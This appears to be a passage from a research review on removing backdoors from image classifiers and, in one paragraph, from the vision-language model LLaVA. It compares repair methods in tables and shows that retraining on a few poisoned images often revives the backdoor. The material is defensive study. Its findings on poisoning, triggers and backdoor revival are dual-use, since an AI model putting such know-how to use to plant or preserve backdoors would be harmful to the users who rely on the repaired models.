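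They trained repaired ResNet-18 models for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For BadNets, five of these images had the patch and the attacker's label, and for Blended, one image had the overlay. The numbers had to be this small because even a clean model would have learned the trigger from ten BadNets images.

The table includes a model that was never poisoned and a repair that uses the true trigger. For that repair, the experimenters added the trigger to a tenth of the tuning images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. The table also includes BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger by first separating out the features needed for ordinary classification. The backdoored models were trained with 5% of the data poisoned, and each figure is the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three runs.

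| Repair | BadNets, repaired | BadNets, retrained | Blended, repaired | Blended, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| True trigger | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| FST | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

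FST left a slightly lower attack success rate than the repair with the true trigger. But after five epochs of retraining, the BadNets backdoor had fully returned in the FST model, while the model repaired with the true trigger still behaved like a clean one.

Some repaired models regained less of the backdoor in this test. At 1% poisoning, the attack success rate of the Blended model repaired with ANP stayed below 1% after retraining, although that of the BadNets model rose to 87%. On the larger ResNet-50, the BadNets model repaired with I-BAU reached only 18%. These differences do not show that patch backdoors return more easily than overlay backdoors, because the test uses five images for one trigger and one for the other.

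The result also matters in practice because people who repair a downloaded model often train it further for their own task, perhaps on unchecked data. The low ASR before retraining is real, though, and a model that is not retrained will not regain its backdoor this way.

The comparison with a never-poisoned model is limited because that model did not go through any defence. A defence might make any network learn new triggers faster, which could be tested by putting a never-poisoned model through the same defence. The repair with the true trigger partly answers this objection, because it also fine-tunes the network but does not make it learn new triggers faster.

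### Why the backdoor returns, and path-aware minimisation

To explain the relearning, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the victim, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$, and measured the ASR along the line between them:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1 .$$

At t = 1, every repaired model had a low ASR. For most defences, the ASR climbed above 20% once the victim's parameters made up more than half of the mix. When the repair used the true trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the victim's share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop just outside the region where the backdoor works, so a little retraining moves the model back into it. Wei and colleagues' extrapolation experiment points to the same conclusion.

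Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), makes the repair work against the backdoor at a point nearer the victim. It uses clean images together with images that carry a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;L\!\left(f\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2};\,x\right),\,y\right).$$

Here W is the model under repair and ρ is the length of a step back towards the victim. Each round works as follows:

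1. Find the direction from the current parameters W to the victim's parameters $W_0$.
2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, where the backdoor is stronger.
3. Compute the gradient there on a batch of clean and triggered images.
4. Return to W and take a step using that gradient.

PAM resembles FT-SAM but chooses a different direction. That choice seems to matter, because when FT-SAM used the same reconstructed triggers, retraining brought the attack success rate on BadNets back to 100%. PAM reduced the attack success rate to 1.1% on BadNets and 1.7% on Blended, and retraining raised it only to 3.9% and 2.7%. PAM also lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on BadNets and 1.4 on Blended.

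Increasing the step length, ρ, lowers both the ASR after retraining and clean accuracy. On Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR from 33.3% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used 0.9 for BadNets and 0.5 for Blended, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

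### Follow-ups in 2026

Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test on ten attacks in June 2026, mostly at 10% poisoning. They also tested their own method, BI-BAU, which searches for changes to images that activate the backdoor but preserve their content. It then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, with penalties that push the parameters against the direction of backdoor training. The table gives the ASR after repair and, following the arrow, after retraining.

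| Repair | BadNets | Blended | SIG | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.6% → 70.8% |
| ANP | 0.6% → 3.6% | 4.3% → 27.5% | 12.0% → 71.2% | 0.7% → 75.0% |
| SAU | 3.0% → 96.9% | 8.0% → 45.2% | 35.2% → 88.1% | 3.1% → 88.5% |
| PAM | 0.0% → 58.1% | 0.4% → 20.0% | 4.0% → 69.6% | 6.7% → 82.5% |
| BI-BAU | 2.7% → 3.6% | 0.1% → 4.3% | 0.5% → 33.8% | 1.4% → 11.6% |

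The broad finding of 2024 holds, since a few images could still revive the backdoor after most repairs. However, PAM did much worse than in its designers' tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on BTI-DBF, whose reconstructions are poor when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. That explanation is plausible for SIG and Refool but less so for BadNets, against which PAM had worked well in 2024.

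ANP changed in the other direction, with its attack success rate after retraining on BadNets falling from 100% to 3.6%. It also reduced accuracy more, by 3.8 points compared with 0.3 in 2024, so heavier pruning may have erased more of the backdoor. The tests may also differ. Zhu and colleagues describe adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images, whereas Min and colleagues used nearly a thousand. Unless 0.02% is a typo for 2%, the two sets of results are not comparable.

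Refool shows that a backdoor can return even after training on the true trigger. The attack uses many different reflections, and a model that learns to ignore some of them may still respond to others.

Over the ten attacks, BI-BAU came closest to the results obtained with the true trigger, with an average ASR after retraining of 12.5% compared with 10.0% for the true trigger. It lowered clean accuracy by an average of 6.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also set its learning rate and other weights differently for attacks such as SIG and Refool, which again assumes knowledge that a defender lacks. On a vision transformer treated with the same version of BI-BAU, retraining raised the ASR of BadNets from 3.3% to 55.0%, while that of Blended reached only 6.9%.

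The same problem occurs in models that answer questions about images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* retrained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After fine-pruning or CLP, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. The comparison does not include a model that was never poisoned, so it does not show how close OrthoPurify comes to complete removal.

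### Looking inside the repaired model

Retraining is an indirect way to find remains of a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity, using a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. It measures how similar the repaired model's activity on triggered images is to the victim's, in the neurons that respond most to the real trigger. The similarity is scaled to 1 for the victim and 0 for a clean model, and the coefficient is the average over all layers.

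Zhu and colleagues then pass the coefficient through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1, and treat values near 0 as the best. With the standard sigmoid, a clean model would score 0.5 and the victim 0.73. A score near 0 would mean that the repaired model resembles the victim even less than a clean model does, so it would not show that the repaired model is clean.

The scores also don't match the results of the relearning test. On BadNets, SAU scored 0.17 and ANP 0.62, which suggests that SAU removed more of the backdoor, but retraining brought SAU's model back to 96.9% and ANP's to only 3.6%. The two methods show the same reversal on WaNet. Even after a repair changes how the trigger-sensitive neurons respond, retraining on a few examples can restore the model's old behaviour.
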